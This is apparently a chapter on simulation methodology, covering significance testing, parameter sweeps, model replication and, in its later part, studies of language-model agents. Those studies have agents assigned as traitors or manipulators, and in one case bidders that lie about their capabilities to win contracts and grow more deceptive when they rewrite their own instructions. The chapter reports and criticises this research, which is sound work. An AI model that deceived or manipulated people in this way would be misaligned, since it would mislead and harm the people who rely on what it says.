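Experimenters often test whether a difference is statistically significant by calculating a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions did not really differ. Reviewers sometimes ask modellers for the same test. *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* (White, Rassweiler and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons to refuse.

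One problem with p-values in a parameter sweep is that modellers choose the number of runs and can easily add more. Suppose two settings have true collapse rates of 50% and 51%, and the simulated rates match these exactly. With 100 runs of each setting, the p-value is about 0.89. With 20,000 runs of each it falls to about 0.05, and with 100,000 it is below 0.00001. The p-value mainly reflects the number of runs, since the difference is one percentage point in every case.

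White and colleagues describe a model of lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed on rocky reefs. The modellers compared three assumptions about how lobsters hunt, using a test with nearly 24,000 degrees of freedom, and got a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. They disregarded the p-value and concluded from plots of the results that the choice of assumption had little effect. White and colleagues agree with disregarding the p-value, but would have preferred the modellers to measure the effect size and compare it with a threshold for ecological importance set beforehand.

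Their other reason is that the hypothesis being tested is already known to be false. The programmer gave the two sets of runs different rules, so the outputs differ, and the open question is by how much. This is true of most comparisons but not all. In the example model, doubling k and every payoff together has no effect at all, and in a complicated program a modeller may not know in advance which changes will have no effect.

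Troitzsch similarly argues in *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically* that, in the social sciences, the size of an effect matters much more than its existence. Secchi and Seri (2016) reviewed agent-based studies in management research and found that most had too little statistical power, meaning too few runs to detect a difference reliably, while some had too much. A modeller can address both concerns by first deciding what difference would matter. If a change in the collapse rate from 50% to 60% is the smallest worth knowing about, about 385 runs per setting give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. Further runs make the estimate of the difference more precise, and the modeller should report that estimate.

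### What no sweep covers

A parameter sweep changes a model's numerical settings but not its rules. In the example model, honest agents forget every deceiver they catch, and deceivers never choose when to lie. All 25 cells of the table share those two assumptions, and a larger sweep would share them too. Agreement across a large sweep can therefore look like robustness when it reflects a rule shared by every run.

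A modeller can turn some rules into settings, for example by adding a switch for the imitation rule or the activation order to the grid, which doubles or triples the number of runs. In simulations with language-model agents, the wording of the prompt can be a setting too. But nobody can list every rule that a model might have had, so the modeller has to pick the ones most likely to matter. Which rules matter most depends on the model's purpose, and *One size does not fit all* recommends choosing the method of sensitivity analysis by purpose for a similar reason.

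A sweep also can't show which parameter values hold in the real world. The share of cells with a tipping point above one half, 16 of 25, depends on which values the table includes, so it doesn't show that cooperation is robust in 64% of real cases. No one has shown that detection rates of 0.4 and 0.8 are equally common, or that they occur at all. Only measurements could show either, and they are scarce in this field. In *How Models Fail*, Arnold (2015) finds practically no successful empirical application of repeated prisoner's dilemma simulations in over thirty years.

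*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), whose advice on simulation applies well beyond cybersecurity, recommends labelling every parameter as measured, estimated or assumed, and varying the assumed ones. If a conclusion reverses within the plausible range of an assumed parameter, the reversal is the finding to report. In the example model, q = 0.6, k = 0.2 and T = 5 are all assumed, so the unqualified conclusion that honest agents keep out the first deceivers is too strong. At that cost and with that payoff table, they do so if they recognise more than 45% of deceptions.

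### Choosing the ranges before the results

A team can change the conclusion of a sweep by choosing which parameter ranges to report. Suppose a team calls cooperation robust wherever d* exceeds one half. If it reports only detection rates from 0.6 to 0.8, cooperation is robust at 14 of 15 settings. If it reports only rates from 0.4 to 0.6, cooperation is robust at 6 of 15. Both counts are correct, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell that the team also had the other.

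This can happen without any intention to mislead. A modeller tries some values, finds that everyone defects, assumes that the settings are unrealistic and moves to a region with more varied outcomes. Revising the ranges is also standard practice. The workflow in *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) ends with a possible return to the beginning, because the outputs may suggest different ranges. This is sensible for exploration, but it becomes misleading if the modeller reports the final ranges as though they had been the first.

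A modeller who writes down the parameter ranges, outcome measure and number of runs before the main sweep can't later drop a region because of its results. The modeller can still explore in a pilot sweep, as long as the paper reports the pilot's ranges and why they changed. Using new random seeds for the main sweep keeps lucky pilot runs out of the results.

Even when the ranges are fixed in advance, someone who knows the formula for d* can choose detection rates above 0.6 and be sure of a favourable result. Pilot runs also take so little compute that no outsider could tell whether they took place. Giving a reason for each range helps. Publishing the program helps more, because a sceptic can then run the settings left out of the sweep.

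The list of fixed choices should include run length, which modellers seldom think of as a parameter. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt Axelrod's influential 1986 model of how social norms evolve, and found that they could get the opposite of his results by slightly changing some parameters, or just by running the program for longer.

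## Do the results survive when another team rebuilds the model?

Galan and Izquierdo checked Axelrod's result by rewriting his model as a new program from the description in his article. A re-implementation can expose faults that a parameter sweep misses, since all the runs in a sweep use the same code. When the two programs give different results, one of them may contain a mistake, the article may have left out a rule, or the result may depend on a detail that the original author thought harmless.

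### Errors and artefacts

Verification means checking that a program does what its designers intended, while validation means checking that the model is good enough for its purpose. A verified program can still fail validation. For the example model, verification can start with the expected payoffs calculated earlier.

Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) distinguish errors from artefacts in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*. An error is a mismatch between what the developer thinks the program does and what it does, as when a loop meant to cover all agents skips some of them. Nobody can identify an error without knowing what the programmer intended. For example, code that sometimes matches an agent with itself is an error in the example model, because rule 3 excludes it, but Nowak and May wanted their agents to play themselves.

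Some errors come from the computer's arithmetic. Most programs store numbers in a binary form that cannot represent 0.8 exactly. A deceiver in the example model that fools nobody in ten games earns 0.8 each time. Its total should be 8, but adding 0.8 ten times in standard double precision gives 7.999999999999999. An honest agent with a total of 8 should tie with this deceiver, and under rule 6 nothing changes after a tie. In the program, the honest agent comes out ahead, so a deceiver that makes this comparison turns honest. Counting payoffs in units of 0.2 removes the error, because every payoff is then a whole number.

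A program can produce artefacts even when it does exactly what its developer intended. Every model needs some assumptions just to make it run, such as the shape of the grid cells. Galán and colleagues call these accessory assumptions, as opposed to the core assumptions that the model is about. An artefact is a result that comes from an accessory assumption the developer believed to be irrelevant. If cooperation survived on square cells but not on hexagonal ones, and the modeller thought the shape made no difference, its survival would be an artefact. Huberman and Glance argued that the lasting cooperation on Nowak and May's grid was an artefact of updating all agents at once. Verification cannot catch such artefacts, but a second team may find them by making different accessory assumptions.

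### Trust in strangers

In 2002, Michael Macy and Yoshimichi Sato published a model to explain why Americans trust strangers more than Japanese people do in surveys and laboratory experiments. They attributed the difference to mobility. People who move around meet strangers and learn to judge them, while people who stay put trust only their neighbours.

The model has 1,000 agents in neighbourhoods of 10 to 100. In each tick, an agent draws a partner from its neighbourhood or from an open market, and cooperates, defects or refuses to play. It also signals its intentions. Agents with a firm habit of cooperating or defecting send reliable signals, while an undecided agent's signal is no more reliable than chance. Defectors cannot fake a signal, so the model is about reading character imperfectly, not disguise. Agents learn from their own payoffs and from successful neighbours.

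Trust in strangers rose with mobility over most of the range but broke down when nearly everyone moved. Macy and Sato took this as a warning that too much mobility might destroy trust in the United States.

Will and Hegselmann (2008), in *A Replication That Failed*, rebuilt the model from the article and had to guess at several points. In the article, agents gave the "appropriate" signal, which could mean truthful or profitable. The article also did not explain how to divide 1,000 agents into neighbourhoods of 30. In the rebuilt model, moderate mobility again increased trust in strangers, but trust did not break down even at maximum mobility, so the results no longer supported the warning.

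In *Reply to Will and Hegselmann*, Macy and Sato (2008) conceded that they had written "strangers" where they meant newcomers to a neighbourhood, and had rounded down the number of neighbourhoods without saying so. But they pointed out that the new results supported their explanation of the difference between the two countries better than their own had, because mobility now only increased trust. They called their simulations "existence proofs" that mobility could have this effect, and said that neither the positive nor the negative effect appeared at every setting they had tried. The two teams also disagreed about whether Will and Hegselmann had ever asked for the source code.

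Will (2009), in *Resolving a Replication That Failed*, rebuilt the model from the original program and got closely similar results. He also found a rule that the article did not mention. Agents that had just moved did not update their tendency to enter the market until they had spent a full tick in the new neighbourhood. If every agent moves in every tick, none stays long enough to update, which probably explains the breakdown at the highest mobility. When Will removed the delay, mobility no longer affected trust in strangers.

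Macy and Sato responded in 2010 by lowering the learning rate in Will's corrected version from 1.0 to 0.5, so that each outcome changed an agent's behaviour half as much, and both effects reappeared.

| Version | Moderate mobility | High mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2002 | trust rises after a slight dip | trust falls above a rate of 0.9 |
| Rebuilt from the article, 2008 | trust rises | no breakdown |
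| Original without the delay, 2009 | no effect | no effect |
| The same with slower learning, 2010 | trust nearly doubles by a rate of 0.2 | trust falls above 0.2 |

Will thought the delay was "most probably" unintended, which would make it an error. If Macy and Sato had wanted the delay and thought it harmless, the results that depended on it would be artefacts. They now call the delay an unnecessary assumption and say they would use Will's version if they published the model today.

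The claim that mobility can increase trust in a model of this kind survives the exchange. The warning to the United States has much weaker support. Macy and Sato lowered the learning rate after the original value had shown no effect, and in their note they report results for only one lower value. They consider a reversal at a mobility of 0.2 more realistic than one at 0.9 because observed mobility in OECD countries is below 0.3. That comparison works only if a tick represents the period over which the OECD figures count moves, and they give no reason to think it does. Will also found that small changes to the learning rule, including some unrelated to the delay, had large effects.

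### The norm that collapsed later

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Axelrod asked whether a group without a central authority can keep its members from defecting. Each of 20 agents gets one chance to defect per round. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. Before each chance, the program draws the probability that any given agent would see the defection. An agent defects if its boldness exceeds this probability. Each agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its vengefulness. Each punishment takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher.

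After four rounds, agents whose payoffs are at least one standard deviation above the mean leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Mutation makes small random changes to the copies, and all payoffs reset to zero.

Axelrod ran this model five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes. He judged that the norm against defection would collapse, and Galan and Izquierdo later confirmed this with 1,000 runs of a million generations. Axelrod also added a metanorm, under which agents punish anyone they see failing to punish a defector. The norm then held in all five runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

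The norm was also in place after 100 generations in almost every run of the rebuilt program, so more runs of that length would have supported Axelrod's conclusion. But the norm usually collapsed over hundreds of thousands of generations.

A short calculation shows why the norm is fragile. Suppose every agent punishes every defection it sees. A defector gains 3 and each of the others loses 1, so it leads them by 4. If each of the 19 other agents has a chance S of seeing the defection, the defector can expect to lose 19 × 9 × S = 171S, while each of the others can expect to lose 2S by punishing. The defector's lead is therefore 4 − 169S, which is positive only when S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. Selection leaves agents that defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen.

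An agent that fails to punish such a defection is equally unlikely to be seen. When S, the chance of being seen by any one agent, is 1%, a witness loses 2 by punishing but only 18 × 0.01 × 9 = 1.62 on average by doing nothing, since 18 other agents might see it. Leniency is then the better choice, so vengefulness can decline until boldness is advantageous again.

Galan and Izquierdo also changed the settings and rules of the metanorms model one at a time.

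| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | the norm collapses much sooner, and the collapse lasts |
| Cost and severity of metanorm punishment both divided by 10 | the norm collapses quickly |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | the norm holds in almost all runs |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs | the norm almost certainly collapses in the long run |

In the third and strangest result, a stronger temptation to defect protects the norm. With a gain of 10, agents defect at risks of up to 11/169, or 6.5%. Witnesses that do nothing are then more likely to be caught, which keeps vengefulness high.

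Mutation protects the norm in a similar way. When nobody defects, vengefulness doesn't affect payoffs and can drift downwards by chance. Frequent mutation occasionally produces a bold agent, whose defections give vengeful agents an advantage again before vengefulness has drifted far. Comparing random pairs speeds up the drift.

The mathematical note *Axelrod's metanorms models* explains that mutation removes the absorbing states. The starting population therefore affects how soon the norm collapses, but not how often it is in place over a very long run.

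Galan and Izquierdo answer the objection that no society keeps the same rules for a million generations. They say that nothing in the model fixes how much real time a generation represents, and that a claim about sustaining a norm concerns the long run. They do not blame Axelrod, who could not have run anything like a billion generations in 1986. His conclusion was right for the period he simulated, but he had no evidence that it would hold afterwards.

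### What a second team needs to know

Both cases show how small a missing detail can be. Axelrod's article does not say how the program keeps the population at 20 when the copying rule produces 19 or 22 agents, so Galan and Izquierdo removed or duplicated agents at random. Besides the points about activation order listed earlier, a description that another team can rebuild from should cover at least:

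- **Newcomers and newborn agents**, including whether they act, learn and serve as models for others in their first tick
- **Matching**, including whether an agent can meet itself or the same partner twice, and what happens to an agent left without a partner
- **Ties and rounding**, such as what an agent does when two payoffs are equal, or how many neighbourhoods of 30 fit into 1,000 agents
- **Payoff resets**, since Axelrod's agents start each generation at zero, while Macy and Sato's keep a running total
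- **Random seeds**, together with the random-number generator

Even with the same seed, a new program usually uses its random numbers in a different order, so the two teams have to compare distributions of outcomes or, failing that, the direction of each effect.

The ODD protocol ("Overview, Design concepts, Details"), which ecologists introduced in 2006, is a standard format for such descriptions. Its seven elements are purpose, entities and their variables, the schedule of each tick, design concepts, the starting state, input data, and submodels, which specify each process in full. In an ODD description of the example model, shuffled activation would go under the schedule, and the matching and imitation rules would be submodels.

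*Using the ODD protocol and NetLogo to replicate agent-based models* (Grimm, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2009 exercise in which researchers rewrote 18 model descriptions in the ODD format and rebuilt the models. They reproduced at least one main result for 15 models, partly succeeded with two and failed with one, taking five days per model on average. Eight of the original descriptions lacked key information, most often rules, equations or parameter values. The exercise had no comparison group working without ODD and avoided very complex models, so its success rate is weak evidence of how much the format helped.

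An ODD description includes the schedule, but authors can only describe what they know about. If the delay in Macy and Sato's program was unintended, they would have left it out of an ODD description too. The format also doesn't show which assumptions the results depend on. A complete description of Axelrod's model would list the mutation rate, but not the fact that a lower rate speeds up the collapse. Publishing the code fills the gaps in a description, but a team that only reruns the code will reproduce its errors and artefacts.

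### Letting language models do the rebuilding

Rebuilding a model takes days and brings little credit, which may be why few teams do it. Large language models can now write much of the code. In *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?*, Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave 17 of them a complete ODD description of a predator-prey model and asked each for a Python program six times. They checked whether each program ran, then compared its output statistically with that of a validated NetLogo version. Some programs ran but behaved differently from the original. GPT-4.1 consistently produced faithful versions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well but less reliably.

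All 17 language models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the task was easier than working from a typical article, because the predator-prey model was designed for replication. It also already existed in several programming languages, so the language models may have seen its code in training. A rebuild that draws on the original code is a weaker check, because it can repeat the original's accessory choices.

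In *A Dual-LLM Supervised Workflow for Replicating Agent-based Models*, Wang, Lee and Crooks (2026) use two language models under human supervision to move agent-based models from NetLogo to Mesa. A supervisor would need to check the activation order, since NetLogo's `ask` shuffles the agents and Mesa's `do` does not. Outside simulation, AI agents in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reproduced many published social-science results from the articles and data alone. Many of the discrepancies came from missing or ambiguous specifications.

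A rebuild can also fail because of a detail that the article does state. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt a simulation in which a language model makes the agents' choices. Pairs of agents each pick one of two letters and score points if they match, until the population settles on one letter. In the original article, the language model answers as an outside observer predicting a player's choice. With that instruction, 7 of 20 runs settled on the letter that individual agents favoured. When the language model answered as the player instead, all 20 runs settled on that letter, about three times as fast.

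Downes and colleagues also tried six variants that changed other details, and the share stayed between 30% and 55%. With 20 runs per variant, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so some of those details may matter too. Downes and colleagues used a different language model from the original study, so their experiment shows how easily a rebuild can go wrong but does not test the original finding. ODD has no set place for the wording of such instructions, and they propose an extension that adds one. In their review of 28 published simulations with language-model agents, none fully specified how the program called its main language model.

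## What changes when the simulated agents are language models?

In the simulation that Downes and colleagues rebuilt, a language model chose each agent's move. Some researchers now study deception this way. They describe the situation in words and let a large language model produce the agent's messages and moves, instead of writing a rule for when the agent cooperates or lies. Unlike a deceiver of a fixed type, such an agent can choose when a lie is worth telling. But nobody can read the rule it follows, and small changes in the description can alter its behaviour.

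### One turn of a language-model agent

Curvo (2025), in *The Traitors*, describes an agent as two functions. One turns the state of the simulation into text that the agent may see, and the other turns that text into a message or a vote. A turn takes five steps:

1. The program selects what the agent may observe, such as the public conversation but not the other agents' roles.
2. It adds notes from earlier turns. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program stores the agent's suspicions, alliances and plans and inserts them again each time.
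3. It combines all this with the rules of the game and the agent's role and goal. The complete text is the prompt.
4. The model writes a message, which then appears in the other agents' prompts.
5. The model names a move, and the program carries it out.

The last step can hide a fixed rule. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a prisoner's dilemma in which the program asked again if it could not read a reply, and recorded a defection if it could not read the second reply either. If that happened in 5% of moves, those moves would be recorded as defections that no agent had chosen. Ye and colleagues log unreadable replies, so others can check how often this happened.

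In the example model, the modeller sets the detection rate q and the starting share of deceivers d. With language-model agents, both can be results of the run. The cost of deception k disappears unless the modeller deducts a payoff for lying, since a false sentence takes no more computation to generate than a true one. In return, the modeller has to make several new choices:

- which language model to use, and which version of it
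- how to word the rules of the game
- what persona to give each agent, meaning the short description of who it is and what it wants
- how much of the past to put into the prompt, and in what form
- the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is (Curvo used 0.7 and Ye and colleagues 0.3)
- whether the prompt instructs the agent to deceive, allows it to, or doesn't mention deception

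### Deceivers by assignment

The Traitors is based on the party game Mafia. Three of the ten agents are traitors, who know each other's identities and are prompted to deceive. The other seven, the faithful, know that there are three traitors but not who they are. Each night the traitors remove one faithful agent, and each day the survivors talk and vote one agent out. The faithful win if they remove every traitor, and the traitors win once they equal or outnumber the faithful. Curvo ran ten games with each of three models, using the same model for all ten agents in a game.

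| | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful agents' votes that named a traitor | 56% | 55% | 10% |
| Traitors that survived to the end | 33% | 33% | 93% |

In the first vote, a faithful agent chooses among eight others, three of them traitors, so random guessing would be right 37.5% of the time. Faithful GPT-4o agents did far worse. The traitors may have directed suspicion at innocent agents, and they always voted together, which gave any false accusation they backed three of the nine votes.

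Curvo suggests that the ability to deceive may grow faster than the ability to detect deception. The games can't separate the two abilities because GPT-4o traitors faced only GPT-4o opponents, so the same results could come from persuasive traitors or credulous victims. Games in which GPT-4o traitors faced DeepSeek-V3 agents, and the reverse, would separate the two explanations, and Curvo's program already supports mixed populations.

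Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) also assigned deception by role in *CONSCIENTIA*, but they retrained the agents between runs. In a simplified New York City, 150 Blue agents try to reach a destination while 100 Red agents try to persuade them to take routes past billboards. Blue agents don't know who is Red. After each simulation, the researchers labelled examples of behaviour as desirable or undesirable and adjusted the underlying model, Qwen3-4B, to make desirable behaviour more likely. They did this ten times, with separate settings for Blue and Red.

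The share of Blue agents that reached their destination rose unevenly from 46.0% to 57.3%, with the most arrivals in the tenth round of training. The share that passed a billboard was lowest in the eighth round, at 70.7%. Yet Blue agents turned down more than 90% of suggestions to go to a billboard. Both figures can be true because agents received repeated suggestions. If each suggestion had a 10% chance of working, at least one of twelve would work on about 72% of agents (1 − 0.9¹²). By the researchers' count, 84.6% of the Blue agents that rejected a first bad suggestion were still manipulated in the end. A detection rate for a single encounter, like q in the example model, is therefore a poor guide to an agent's safety over many encounters with persistent deceivers.

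Sinha and colleagues infer successful deception from location, counting a Blue agent as "conned" if it visits a billboard at any time, even if no Red agent sent it there. A run without Red agents would show how many visits happen anyway. The same problem affects their finding that 56.6% of agents with a single Red contact were conned, compared with 94.8% of those with several, because an agent that wanders for longer meets more Red agents and also passes more billboards. Judging the conversations directly was even harder. When three language models rated how far each agent had resisted manipulation, their agreement was only 0.204 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.648 when they rated how purposefully the agents travelled.

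### Lying without an assigned role

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let the agents decide whether to lie. Two bidders compete for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. A junior developer would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and a senior one would finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. An honest bid from either would miss one of the client's requirements. GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders write.

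A second copy of GPT-4o, the auditor, compares each statement with the bidder's private profile and counts the false claims. This count is the most direct measure of deception in these studies. In a sample of 50 sessions, the auditor and human experts largely agreed on which messages were deceptive (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

One version of the prompt allowed bidders to misrepresent themselves, and the other told them only to highlight their strengths. The bidders usually lied under both versions. When each bidder sent a single proposal, the six models tested made at least one false claim in 90% to 98% of sessions with permission to misrepresent themselves and in 84% to 94% without it.

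In the main experiment, one bidder reads the record of a session, reflects on why it won or lost, and rewrites its own instructions. With deception allowed, Qwen3-Max-Preview's win rate rose from 0.12 to 0.56 after one rewrite. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition drives agents towards deception, but their figures support a weaker claim. Qwen had already lied in 94% of sessions before the rewrite, and it lied in 98% afterwards. Its false claims per session fell from 3.88 to 3.82, although the paper's text describes an increase. The win rate could have risen because the rewrite made the lies more convincing, or because it improved the bids in some other way.

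The starting figure of 0.12 is also odd. It equals Qwen's win rate in the single-proposal contests, where the opposing bidder had a win rate of only 0.02. The client is supposed to pick one of the two bidders, so the rates should add up to 1, as they do in the contests where the bidders debate. If the client always picked a winner after the rewrite, a win rate of 0.56 would be close to an even chance. All the win rates in the main tables are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that each is based on 50 sessions. The margin of error on 0.56 would then be about 14 percentage points.

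Ying and colleagues also tried steering the rewrite. In ten scenarios with three models, they told some bidders to win at any cost and others to win without lying. Gemini-2.5-Pro won every contest under the honest instruction, but the auditor counted 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi-K2 under that instruction, compared with about 3.7 when the rewrite was unguided. They interpret this as a sign of greater rhetorical effort, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. Because the "honest" bidders still made false claims, their results can't show how well honesty competes. When the researchers moved strategies to nine new scenarios, Qwen won all nine with its deceptive strategy and six with its "honest" one.

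The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term for a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. Testing this claim would require a population in which agents copy or replace one another, whereas in the paper one bidder rewrote its instructions once.

### Paying to check a partner

In most of the models with fixed rules, honest agents can detect deceivers without giving anything up. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) lets agents choose whether to spend coins on checking, and treats a drop in checking as a sign of trust. Four agents can escape from a room if one of them volunteers the right four-part password. Each agent can solve one part, and for the other parts it sees only who has endorsed an answer. It can spend one of its four coins to check another part. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers in a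 round, the program eliminates an agent at random.

Three of the agents run on the language model under test. The fourth is a script that gives right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. Chen compared agents with and without memory of earlier games, which separates trust in a particular partner from general caution. The table shows the average number of checks per game and how many of them concerned the scripted agent's part of the password.

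| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only | Checks aimed at that partner: no memory → after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% → 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% → 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% → 20% |
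| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% → 22% |

Four models checked a reliable partner much less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini's decline is statistically significant in the paper's main table but not significant in its appendix. After an early error, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at the agent responsible, while Opus checked the whole team more. Chen groups Sonnet with Opus, but Sonnet checked the same amount on average with and without the error.

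The timing of errors mattered too. When the partner was wrong in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at that partner. When the two errors came in games one and five, it aimed 24%. An agent that only counted errors would respond about equally to both schedules.

Chen argues that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy, because 99% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. This result is largely due to the game's rules, since the penalty for delay is death and the scripted partner is wrong in at most three of eleven games. Frequent checking might help if the partner lied more often or the penalty for waiting were milder.

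The scripted partner is unreliable rather than deceptive, since it gains nothing from its errors. But the experiment does show that a deceiver would have its best opportunity after a few honest games, when GPT-5.1 agents were checking less than once every two games. Sobkowicz's cooperators became vulnerable in a similar way when their detection deteriorated in the absence of defectors, but that took many generations rather than a few games.

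| Study | What counts as deception | What the prompt says about deceiving | Share of deceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvo | having the traitor role; votes and survival measure its success | instructed | set at 3 of 10 |
| Sinha and colleagues | having the Red role; billboard visits measure its success | assigned as the agent's goal | set at 100 of 250 |
| Ying and colleagues | a claim that contradicts the bidder's private profile | allowed or unmentioned; encouraged in one variant | arose, with false claims in 80% to 100% of sessions |
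| Chen | nothing; one partner makes scripted errors | nothing | no deceivers; one unreliable agent in four, by design |

The amount of deception arose from the agents' own choices only in the bidding contests. None of the four experiments lets successful agents spread through a population, so none can locate a tipping point like d* in the example model.

### The same persona in three layouts

Ye and colleagues tested how far such results depend on details that most modellers would consider harmless. Two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, each with a persona that described it as strategic and intent on maximising its payoff. The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, all with the same meaning, and ran each version 30 times with GPT-5.2.

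Agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when both had the bulleted persona than when both had the paragraph version. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a team that tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout doesn't matter.

The agents also played against a program that always cooperates, where a move earns 3 for cooperating or 5 for defecting. Agents with the tabular persona earned 2.00 more per round than agents with the paragraph, which is the largest difference possible. The tabular agents must therefore have defected in practically every round, and the paragraph agents must have cooperated in practically every round despite their instruction to maximise their payoff. Agents with the bulleted persona earned 1.46 less per round than the tabular agents, so they cooperated with the program about 73% of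 the time, but they cooperated with each other at most 24% of the time. Repeated interaction apparently magnified the effect of the layout, as it would if agents retaliated against occasional defections.

Other changes had smaller effects. Agents cooperated more when the instructions called the two moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit". Showing the history of play as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics, usually changed the cooperation rate by less than 10 points. But the researchers tested the history format only with the paragraph persona, whose agents already cooperated most of the time and so had little room to cooperate more. The format might matter more for agents with the bulleted persona, and researchers who vary one parameter at a time would miss that.

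A second simulation placed 100 agents with fixed opinions about AI regulation on a social network. Showing agents 10 posts instead of 5 made them interact somewhat more with like-minded agents. Raising each agent's chance of acting in a round from 0.3 to 0.5 made no significant difference. That fits the earlier finding that activation order matters most when agents copy the best performer, since these agents did not copy each other's opinions.

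Ye and colleagues ask researchers to match the strength of their claims to the checks behind them. An exploratory result should at least survive a change of prompt, seed and model. A claim about a mechanism needs checks on personas, memory, interaction rules and measurement, and a claim meant to guide policy needs the most. Their audit has five steps:

1. State the claim.
2. List the design choices to vary, and say which of them are part of the claim and which should be irrelevant to it.
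3. Write down, before running anything, which changes in the results would still leave the claim standing.
4. Report how much the results moved.
5. Limit the claim to the conditions under which it held.

A result that changes with the structure of the social network may still hold for some networks, but one that changes with the layout of a persona probably reflects how the modeller presented the task. Ye and colleagues sort the choices worth varying into 13 groups. Trying two options in each would take 8,192 combinations, or about 246,000 runs at 30 runs per combination. Changing one group at a time takes 14 settings and 420 runs for each language model, but misses interactions between groups. Ye and colleagues recommend starting with the choices most likely to affect the claim and testing several models before making claims about language-model agents in general.

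The same check would be useful for the bidding contests. Ying and colleagues kept the wording of their prompts fixed, so nobody knows whether Qwen's win rate would have risen as much if the scenario had been described differently.

### Is the extra realism worth it?

In a conventional simulation, a modeller who wants deceivers to choose when to lie must think of the strategy and write it as a rule. Language-model agents can come up with strategies the modeller did not anticipate. They can also tailor a lie to the listener and question one another's claims, as the debating bidders do.

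A language model agent's intent is harder to establish than that of an agent following a fixed rule. The modeller can check the rule to see whether a betrayal was planned, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is more output from the same model. Ying and colleagues treat their agents' written reflections as evidence of intent, and report that Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns after unguided rewriting. Sinha and colleagues cite a warning against reading such text as a record of reasoning. The reflections do show that the lies were often not simple factual errors, because the agents themselves labelled them as deception.

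Running time and token use are easier to measure. One game of The Traitors takes about ten minutes and 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). At that rate, the full grid of 468,750 runs described earlier would take almost nine years on one machine and use about 234 billion tokens. The example model would be poorly suited to direct conversion because each activation involves 40 moves, so a run of 1,000 ticks would need four million decisions from the language model.

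Researchers therefore settle for few runs. Curvo ran ten games per model, and Chen ran five to ten series of games for each condition with memory. That is enough to detect a difference as large as the one between 33% and 93% of traitors surviving, but not to locate a tipping point, where outcomes vary most from run to run.

Companies update and withdraw language models, whereas a conventional program will still run years later. Once a model is gone, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly, even with the original prompts and seeds. For this reason, Chen limits every claim to six dated model versions. The three models in The Traitors date from 2024, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so GPT-4o's low detection rate is poor evidence about current models.

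The models may also have learned about these games in training. Many texts discuss the prisoner's dilemma, often with the same payoffs, and Mafia is a popular game with well-known tactics. An agent that plays tit for tat may be repeating what those texts recommend instead of responding to the payoffs in its prompt. A modeller could test this by keeping the familiar description but changing the payoffs so that cooperation always earns more. An agent that still defected would be responding to the description rather than the payoffs. None of these four studies includes this test. Comparing the agents with human players would not distinguish the two explanations either, because the training texts also describe how people play.

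Modellers can avoid much of the expense by using language-model agents to discover strategies and conventional agents to test them. In a sample of 1,500 journeys by Blue agents, Sinha and colleagues found that the most common and most damaging tactic was to repeat the same kind of bad advice. It appeared in 673 cases and led to a billboard in 93.9% of them. A modeller could add this tactic to a conventional simulation with one line of code, then run the simulation thousands of times, varying how often deceivers repeat themselves and how long their victims remember a refusal.

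## How can such a model be calibrated and tested against data?

A modeller who adds persistent deceivers to a conventional simulation must set how often the deceivers repeat themselves and how long their victims remember. Calibration means choosing such values so that the model's output matches data. A well-calibrated model can still fail validation, because different rules and parameter values can produce the same output.

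### From patterns to parameter values

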